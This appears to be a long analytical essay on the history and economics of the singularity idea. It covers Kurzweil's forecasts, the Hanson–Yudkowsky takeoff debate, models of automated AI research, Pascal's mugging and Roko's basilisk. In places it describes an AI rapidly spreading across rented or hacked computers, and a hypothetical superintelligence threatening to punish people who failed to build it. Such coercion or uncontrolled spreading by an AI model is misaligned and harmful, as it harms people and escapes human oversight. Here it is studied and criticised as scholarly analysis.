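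Armstrong thought that getting about half right was pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead, but it is hard to judge how good because no other forecaster had made forecasts on the same list of predictions. The twenty-year results are more damaging to the law, because Kurzweil claims that steady trends make the distant future more predictable than people suppose, and his twenty-year forecasts were less accurate than his ten-year ones.

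The 2001 essay contains several technical forecasts that leave less room for interpretation.

| Forecast in 2001 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain (2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second) by 2010 | 2013 |
| Computers read and understand documents during the 2010s, then read the world's literature | Language models did roughly this from about 2020 |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain around 2023 | Still short in 2025, by a factor of about 7 to 200 |
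| Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain from inside by 2030 | Still open, with no sign of it |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was a few years early, but it was much closer than those of people who expected computing to stall. He also deserves credit for the second forecast, which he made when few researchers expected programs to learn language by reading. He added that once one machine had learned a skill, others could copy it in seconds, which is how companies distribute trained models today.

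Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 looked eccentric for a long time. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a harder milestone, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median forecast was 2061 in their 2016 survey and 2047 in their 2023 survey. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on his forecast with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, but it requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. Still, AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, and Kurzweil, who named 2029 a quarter of a century ago, has come closer than most of his critics. His reasoning has held up less well, because he relied chiefly on scanning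 and copying the brain.

### A surge or a date

Some people who shared most of Kurzweil's hopes rejected his timetable. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) agreed that only better technology could repair the damage technology does, and said he would "salute our new overlords" if witty machines made people obsolete. But he did not share Kurzweil's optimism about how soon any of this would happen.

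Max More, the leader of the Extropians, debated the Singularity with Kurzweil by email in 2002. More distinguished Vinge's event horizon and the rise of superintelligent machines from a surge, in which many technologies advance quickly but unevenly. He preferred the idea of a surge, as he had in 1998. He thought economic, legal and cultural obstacles would hold some technologies back more than others, and he worried that talk of one great event would attract passive believers waiting for a rapture.

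Kurzweil was closer to More than his book titles suggest. He had already written that there would be "no discontinuity" in the mathematical sense, and he thought that people who merged with their machines would experience the change as gradual. But a smooth curve has no point that marks the singularity, so he had to choose a date. He chose 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to be growing by a billion times the human total each year by then. On his curve, a threshold of a million times would have moved the date about seven years earlier, and a trillion times would have moved it about seven years later.

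More's version has fitted events better so far. Kurzweil expected revolutions in biology, nanotechnology and AI to reinforce one another on roughly the same schedule. Machines became able to hold a conversation close to the time he predicted, but the robots the size of blood cells that were meant to map the brain have not been built.

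## LessWrong and the argument from self-improvement, 2006–2024

Robin Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to the new forum LessWrong, whose members took up his view of the singularity along with his essays on clear thinking. Yudkowsky had given up recursive Moore's law in 1998, and he now based his case, as Good had, on the feedback from an AI that improves its own design rather than on extrapolating past growth.

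Past growth rates could not confirm or refute this argument because no machine had yet improved itself in this way. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore argued about which historical events most resembled such self-improvement.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged blog posts through November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed along. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom", which imitates the sound of something going up in flames, was their word for a sudden takeoff.

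Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, and asked readers to judge it as if they were investors. UberTool owns a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep nearly all its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He then described Douglas Engelbart, who had tried something close to it. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and in 1968 he showed them to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs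 "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds should be different.

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky replied that an improvement matters only if people can reinvest it in making better tools. Computers helped with office work, which does not produce better computers. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some good programmers still did without it. This explains why Engelbart's loop fizzled out, but it also implies that a loop can exist and be too weak to matter, so Yudkowsky still had to show that an AI's loop would be strong.

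Eliezer Yudkowsky's main evidence for the argument from self-improvement was human evolution. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have brains with much the same anatomy, but only people build cities. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when modelling other minds helped our ancestors to model their own. In *Hard Takeoff* he inferred that a few final changes to a mind might greatly increase its power, though he said the evidence suggested this only "lightly".

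He also thought an AI could grow much faster than a brain. Our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in about five million years, while an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. Even without extra machines, the right program might think at computer speed as soon as someone wrote it, since processors ran at two billion steps a second and neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Shulman and Sandberg argued in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that if software is what holds AI back, the later it arrives, the more cheap hardware will be available and the more abrupt the takeoff will be.

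Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either peter out or go "FOOM". He thought it unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed for people to follow the process. Yet he also wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. A commenter objected that he then had no grounds for ruling out one that took six months or longer. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still know that it would have to pass through a small region of space to hit the Earth. But astronomers know the range of paths the asteroid could take, and Yudkowsky had no such knowledge of possible AIs.

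### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson expected rapid change. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) summarises Hanson's reading of economic history, in which the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 280, and industry by a factor of 60. Another step of that size would cut it to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was software copies of human brains, which firms could duplicate cheaply.

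Two earlier steps, farming and industry, are very little to extrapolate from, but they support Hanson's claim, which Yudkowsky disputed, that growth would be spread across an economy. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson listed conditions that decide how far a winner pulls ahead, including how much information leaks to rivals and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, which was central to his argument. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term.

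Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011 and still disagreed. AI's development since then partly supports both of them. Several leading companies have stayed close to one another, which fits Hanson's expectation that knowledge would leak. Yudkowsky expected general methods to beat hand-written knowledge, and he dismissed Cyc, a project Hanson admired, in which staff had spent decades typing in facts. Language models proved Yudkowsky right about the method, though they depend on absorbing enormous amounts of knowledge, which Hanson had thought essential. None of this tests the takeoff itself, because people still do part of the research.

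### The exponent that decides the matter

A few weeks after the debate, Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, asked the SL4 mailing list to put its disagreements into equations, so that members could see which model each of them had in mind. One formula covers most of the views on offer. Let A be an AI's capability and k a constant:

dA/dt = kA^p

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

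| p | First four doublings (years) | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years | A becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | A keeps doubling every year |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 75 years | Growth continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling |

Yudkowsky's prediction amounts to a claim that p is very unlikely to be close to 1, but growth can look steady even if p is not exactly 1. The ten doublings take 8.6 years when p is 1.05 and 11.7 years when it is 0.95. Few observers could tell either from an exponential over a thousandfold increase. Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that the pace also depends on k. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond, which gives exponential growth at any interest rate, with no threshold between slow and fast.

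By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted the mathematics that his earlier arguments had lacked. In his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He quoted Sandberg's complaint that there was "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. When he announced the report on LessWrong, he said he hoped economists would work on its open problems.

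Several later did, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones had published in 1995 to describe human research:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, so progress slows in percentage terms whenever β is positive.

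Automation changes this. Suppose AIs do all the research and A measures how efficiently their software runs. Doubling A then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A and the exponent becomes:

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is above 1. As with recursive Moore's law, an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. In this model the AIs become more numerous but not cleverer, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming cleverer.

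The equation leaves out two other influences on p. If AIs also design better chips, the workforce grows for a second reason, but only after factories have made the chips. If researchers need computing power for experiments, a growing workforce sharing a fixed stock of chips will spend more time waiting for results, so each added researcher contributes less.

### Bloom's figures for Moore's law

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by doing about eighteen times as much research. Thorstad relies on this result and similar ones in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation,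 but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Neither side had these numbers in the 1998 debate. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, which many people cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, has to be set against how much chips improved. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over the period, so an eighteen-fold increase in effort means that each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. An AI workforce that doubled with every doubling of chip power would grow much faster than that. In Jones's equation, the returns to research are about 5, well above the threshold of 1 for an intelligence explosion.

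There are good reasons to be cautious about the 5. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the return to researchers alone must be lower. A chip with twice as many transistors does not necessarily run twice as many researchers. The figure also applies to an industry whose factories take years to build. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, because productivity has fallen steeply in drug research. Still, the data show that research can get much harder while its returns stay high enough for acceleration.

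### The curve of capability

Some LessWrong members rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. The best-known argument against it is the 2010 post "The Curve of Capability", subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. The post compares two memory upgrades its writer made to home computers, one of half a megabyte in the late 1980s and a more recent one of 2,048 megabytes. The second was about 4,000 times larger, but both felt about the same because each doubled the computer's memory. The post proposed as a general rule that each doubling of resources brings the same gain in capability. Its examples included chess and Go programs, which gained a roughly constant number of rating points per doubling of computing power, and rocketry, where every advance had taken several times more energy and labour than the one before.

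Human intelligence was an exception to the rule. The author explained that chimpanzees already had superb perception, movement and social reasoning and lacked only the ability to handle symbols, so filling that one gap transformed everything else. Computers had no such gap, because people were working on every promising part of AI. Engineers also copy one another all the time, whereas other species couldn't copy our ancestors' genes.

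The first commenter to reply argued that better methods can matter far more than additional computing power. Cryptographers had published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and by one estimate factoring it would take about 10¹⁵ years. Volunteers factored it within two decades, mostly because of new algorithms. Another commenter asked whether anything could falsify the theory, since its supporters could fit almost any advance onto the curve afterwards.

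The rule also allows the explosion that its author wanted to rule out. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds one unit of capability, and each unit shortens the wait for the next doubling by 10%. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much capability speeds up research, which the examples in the post don't measure. The point about copying is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect that one group will find it hard to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

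### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become smarter than people by several orders of magnitude. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Believers usually argue for faster growth, as in a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad holds that such claims are implausible at the outset and need very strong evidence.

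He gives four further reasons for doubt, which Harris summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum:

- good ideas become harder to find;
- progress has many components, and any one that can't be sped up may hold back the rest;
- money, energy and physics set limits;
- performance rises much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

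Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least as large an increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in ability let him design a computer when most people could not. Thorstad answers that one example supports the proposal at only one level of intelligence, while the argument needs it to hold at every level up to the superhuman. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled computing power every 18 months, and inferred that more intelligent designers would double it faster. Bloom's figures show that the effort was far from constant. Thorstad is right on both points, but correcting Bostrom's premise does not remove the acceleration, because each doubling took only slightly more effort than the last.

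A commenter on Harris's summary added that standard models of economic growth assume ideas get harder to find, yet still predict hyperbolic growth once machines can do nearly all work. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He considered them one reason for doubt and was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome them. Another commenter thought that shortages rarely stop progress because one input can replace another. A company short of data, for instance, can look for methods that need less of it. A third asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would satisfy Thorstad.

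In the same discussion, Thorstad wrote that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential. Yakovenko's figures for world population contradict this, since they follow a hyperbola for most of three centuries. But the population grew only about tenfold in that time before the acceleration stopped, and Thorstad cites the doomsday formula as a warning against extending such curves. He therefore has a good case against confident forecasts of growth by many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a shorter burst in which AI becomes, say, a hundred times more capable, which might be enough to bring about most of what believers hope for or fear.

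### Would automated AI research clear the threshold?

Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure the returns to research on AI software directly. Ege Erdil and colleagues compared past progress in several kinds of software with the research that went into it. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, takes returns of about 1.25 from their work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

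*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. All three are above the threshold of 1, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p about 1.39. Better software now halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. From that starting point, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

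The forecast is very sensitive to the combination of λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that it at most doubles the speed. *GATE* notes that the ratio λ/β is easier to measure than either number alone. This ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table compares three pairs of values with the same 4.5-month start.

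| Values used | λ | β | λ/β | p | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| Same ratio, with λ limited to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months |
| *GATE* | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.08 | About 6 years |

All three cases are explosive on paper, but governments and companies could do far more to prepare in six years than in 17 months.

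The estimates may also be too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from larger machines. The returns would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but they say nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that way. Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one exceptional researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

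Training time is another constraint. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling would have to take about 16 days, but training a leading model can now take three months or more. Companies can improve a model after training, and better methods shorten the training itself, though nobody knows by how much. Ord expects growth to speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, then stay at that rate until it nears a ceiling. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

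Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that past data can settle the question. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test each change before making the next. The usual equation doesn't include this limit. If methods for dividing up research improve more slowly than the AI workforce grows, an explosion will be slower than forecast. If those methods improve slowly enough, progress will settle at a higher but steady rate.

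All these models also assume that AI takes over software research completely. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a 2026 forum post, describes a case in which AIs work on their own but soon run out of the discoveries they are good at making, so human researchers remain valuable. The feedback is then weaker than the equation implies.

Feedback through the rest of the economy could offset some of this. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining acceleration at about 50% through software alone, about 65% through better chip designs alone and 80% through producing more chips. These percentages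 are judgements. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious, concluding that automated research may not transform economic growth unless machines also take over production.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close. Trammell has proposed an experiment that would narrow the range of estimates. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and record the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

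## Wagers and threats from a future machine, 2007–2026

Models of self-improvement are attempts to estimate how likely a singularity is and how fast it would arrive. Members of the online communities also argued about how to act when a probability is tiny but the stakes are enormous, and about whether a machine that does not yet exist could threaten people alive today. Critics usually consider this strategic reasoning the weakest part of singularity belief.

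### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God. A believer loses a few worldly pleasures if God does not exist, but gains infinite happiness if God does. The expected value of a bet is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so by this calculation everyone should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

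The standard reply to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible too. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Unbelief then also has infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer favours either choice. Yudkowsky thought this reply defeated the original wager, but not a version with finite stakes.

In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. The number 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the probability that he isn't would have to be unimaginably small to offset a number that large.

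The trap is easier to see with smaller numbers. Suppose a listener follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit needed to describe a claim halves its probability. Suppose also that the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe when it has 10¹⁰⁰ victims, and that each zero he adds to the exponent takes ten more bits.

| Threatened deaths | Length of the story | Probability | Expected deaths |
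|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits | 10⁻³⁰¹ | 10⁻²⁰¹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,010 bits | 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 10⁶⁹⁶ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1,020 bits | 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 10⁹⁶⁹³ |

If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. The listener should therefore refuse when the mugger threatens 10¹⁰⁰ people and pay when he threatens 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the listener refuses, the mugger only has to name a bigger number, because a few extra bits can describe a number larger by any factor he likes.

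Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and he posed the case as an unsolved problem for anyone who reasons by expected value. A person can dismiss the mugger instinctively, but an AI that strictly maximised expected value would lack that instinct, and a joker's threat could outweigh the fate of the Earth in its calculations. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant with three colleagues in 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, so he put the problem to the readers of Overcoming Bias. In *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), Bostrom rewrote the case as a dialogue in which the mugger promises a finite reward and Pascal hands over his wallet.

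### How to refuse the mugger

One of the first commenters argued that refusing was as likely to save the victims as paying, so the two possibilities cancelled out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Even a tiny difference between the two probabilities restores the problem, because the listener must multiply it by the number of victims.

A limit on utility solves the problem. If no outcome can be worse than, say, 10¹⁵ deaths, a threat with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁴ is worth ignoring whatever number the mugger names. But someone who accepts this limit must be almost indifferent between a catastrophe that kills 10¹⁵ people and one that kills a thousand times as many. Having no limit also causes problems, however. Peter de Blanc, one of the colleagues Yudkowsky had consulted, proved in 2007 that if an agent sets no limit on the value of what it may experience and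 rules out no computable hypothesis, the expected value of every action is undefined.

Hanson suggested adjusting the probability instead. If the fate of N people depends on one person, a randomly chosen member of that world has only about one chance in N of being that person. The probability then falls as fast as the stakes rise, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that this penalty makes some truths impossible to learn. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed his powers, what the listener saw would be far too weak as evidence to overcome odds of one in 3^^^^3.

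*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from 2015, proposes ignoring very small probabilities. Expected value makes sense as a guide when someone faces enough gambles for good and bad luck to average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with a chance of 10⁻³⁰⁴. The post concedes that any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A threshold can also hide a large risk made up of many small ones. A one-in-ten risk might consist of a million separate ways for something to go wrong, each with a probability of one in ten million, and a person who ignored everything below one in a million would miss all of them.

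Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should treat an estimate of a huge benefit as an unreliable measurement. Let X be the estimated benefit, e its likely error and s the typical size of the benefits that comparable actions really bring. If benefits and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

adjusted estimate = X·s²/(s² + e²)

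If s is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate, as it would be for a bare assertion, a claimed benefit of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001. Extravagant promises without evidence therefore deserve less weight than modest ones, which matches how sensible people treat strangers with incredible offers. But the result relies on the bell curve, and if a few actions do bring enormous benefits, the adjustment should be much smaller.

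Critics often dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. The comparison does not fit members who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, such as the LessWrong author who put the chance at 30 to 60%, but it may still fit the effect of a single donation. Suppose that a billion dollars of research would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Five dollars would then cut it by 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 0.4 lives, or 400 times what the charity could save with the same five dollars. The probability is tiny only because many donors share the effect, just as many voters share in deciding an election, so the donor mainly needs to know whether anyone has evidence for the one percentage point.

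The argument does become a mugging when it rests entirely on the numbers. If a donor counts 10³⁰ future people, one chance in a billion billion of saving them is worth a trillion lives, and almost any guess about the effect of research will justify giving. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this point with a stranger who asks Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

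### Bargaining without contact

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued for refusing the mugger because anyone known to pay would attract more muggers. This argument is about policies, and LessWrong's members soon became interested in how far a policy could influence other agents. The cryptographer Wei Dai wrote in March 2010 that the Singularity Institute had invited him to a small workshop on decision theory. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told members of a mailing list he had founded that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong.

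These wagers and threats are easiest to understand through the prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong reference entry *Roko's basilisk* gives a version with money. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, people should consider only what their choice causes. Each player should therefore defect, because defecting pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects.

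Now suppose each player faces an exact copy of themselves. Both copies will reach the same decision, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks better. Yudkowsky tried to justify this answer with timeless decision theory, and Dai with updateless decision theory. Under these theories, two agents can cooperate if each knows enough about how the other reasons, even if they cannot communicate and live centuries apart. Supposed deals of this kind are called acausal bargaining.

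Roko, a LessWrong user, noticed that such a link might also transmit threats. In the entry's example, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay him now.

### Roko's post and the ban

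On 23 July 2010 Roko applied this idea to the singularity in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko reasoned that every day without the benevolent superintelligence Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 meant deaths it could have prevented, so the machine would want people to have built it sooner. It might therefore have committed to punishing anyone who knew about the danger of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to prevent it. It would single out people who had thought about this argument, since only they could respond to the threat.

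Roko offered this as a reason not to build Yudkowsky's machine. Many retellings reverse the point and present the argument as a call to serve a future tyrant. The argument needs all of these assumptions:

1. One superintelligence comes to dominate the world and cares greatly about how early people built it.
2. It can find out who knew of the threat and failed to help, and can still punish them, perhaps by simulating the dead.
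3. People now alive can predict its policy accurately, not merely imagine it.
4. Some of them will help because of that prediction.
5. The machine will carry out the punishment afterwards.

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that only thinking about blackmailers in sufficient detail could give them a motive, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the site for several years. People came to call the idea a basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

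In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work, and that nobody, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail even deliberately. In another statement, which RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at "~0". He also called the deletion "a huge mistake". He explained that he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed could harm its readers, and that he had been thinking of a whole class of similar ideas.

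Yudkowsky's original comment largely supports this account. He wrote that the right policy was obviously to ignore such blackmail, but also that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". So in 2010 he did think some version might be dangerous. Writers who claim that he accepted Roko's conclusion are wrong, and so are defenders who claim that he only wanted to spare readers distress.

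The ban gave the idea an audience it would probably never have had. A few months later an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site critical of fringe beliefs, inferred from the deletions that LessWrong's members "really do believe that". RationalWiki remained the main public source for years because the ban kept LessWrong's members from correcting it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how Musk and Grimes later met through the idea. Roko later regretted the post, according to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*.

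### The threat as a game

Suppose one person's help leaves the machine 100 units better off and the person 10 units worse off. Suppose also that punishing someone leaves the machine 1 unit worse off and the victim 1,000 units worse off.

| The person | The machine | Result for the person | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Does nothing | −10 | +100 |
| Refuses | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
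| Refuses | Punishes | −1,000 | −1 |

Once the machine exists, the person has already helped or refused. Punishing a refusal lowers the machine's payoff by 1 and cannot change the past, so a machine that considers only the effects of its actions will not do it. People who foresee this will ignore the threat, which game theorists call non-credible.

A defender of Roko can reply that the machine might follow a policy instead of deciding afresh. Governments imprison murderers because the policy deters other people, even though prison cannot bring back the dead. The machine's policy would have to deter people who lived before the machine existed, which it could do only if they predicted the policy correctly.

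Let g₁ be the share of people who help if the machine really will punish, and g₀ the share who help if it will not. For each person, a machine that punishes gets 100g₁ − (1 − g₁) on average, and one that doesn't gets 100g₀. Punishment therefore pays only if

100(g₁ − g₀) > 1 − g₁

| What people are like | g₁ | g₀ | Machine that punishes | Machine that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot tell which machine is coming | 10% | 10% | 9.1 | 10 |
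| They can tell, and never give in to threats | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| They can tell, and threats put some of them off | 5% | 10% | 4.05 | 10 |
| They can tell, and some give in | 10% | 0% | 9.1 | 0 |

Punishing people benefits the machine only if people can read its intentions and some give in. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the code of a superintelligence that might exist decades later. If frightened people help anyway, the machine already has their money and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, arguing that a blackmailer would much prefer to have people believe the threat and then spend nothing on carrying it out.

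Threats put some people off, including Roko, who concluded that nobody should build the machine. A policy of threats meant to speed up the machine's construction will delay it if the threats turn potential supporters into opponents.

The resources needed to punish people are a weaker objection than they first appear. With these numbers, the policy would benefit the machine if just 1% of people could work out its intentions and gave in. If early creation were worth a billion times the resources used to punish someone, one person in a billion would be enough. The case against the basilisk therefore rests mainly on people's inability to predict the machine and their freedom to refuse.

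Rival machines weaken the threat further, as rival gods weakened Pascal's wager. One possible superintelligence might punish people who failed to help it, another might punish those who helped its competitor, and a third might punish anyone who gave in to threats. Nobody can give all their disposable income to each of them. A defender may plausibly object that machines with eager builders are more likely to exist than machines that punish their builders, but this does not establish which machine to obey, and a person who obeyed the wrong one would gain nothing.

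Someone who prefers timeless or updateless decision theory can accept several steps of Roko's argument. Choices can be linked without one causing the other, as with the copies in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent may also benefit from being the kind that keeps its promises or carries out its threats after the occasion has passed. So such a person cannot dismiss the basilisk just by saying that the future doesn't cause the past, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this.

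They would reject the claims that people know enough about the machine and that a rational victim should give in. Yudkowsky holds that a well-designed agent accepts acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignores blackmail, which removes the motive to threaten it. He admitted in 2010 that nobody had yet proved this formally. It is hard to define blackmail precisely enough to separate it from hard bargaining, and to explain why the victim's commitment to refuse should take precedence over the blackmailer's commitment to punish. These are open problems in decision theory, but even if they were solved in the blackmailer's favour, people would still have no access to the machine's code.

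### How many people believed it

Most LessWrong members who replied to Roko in 2010 rejected the argument. The LessWrong entry quotes Gwern, a writer and long-standing member, as saying only a few users seemed to take it very seriously.

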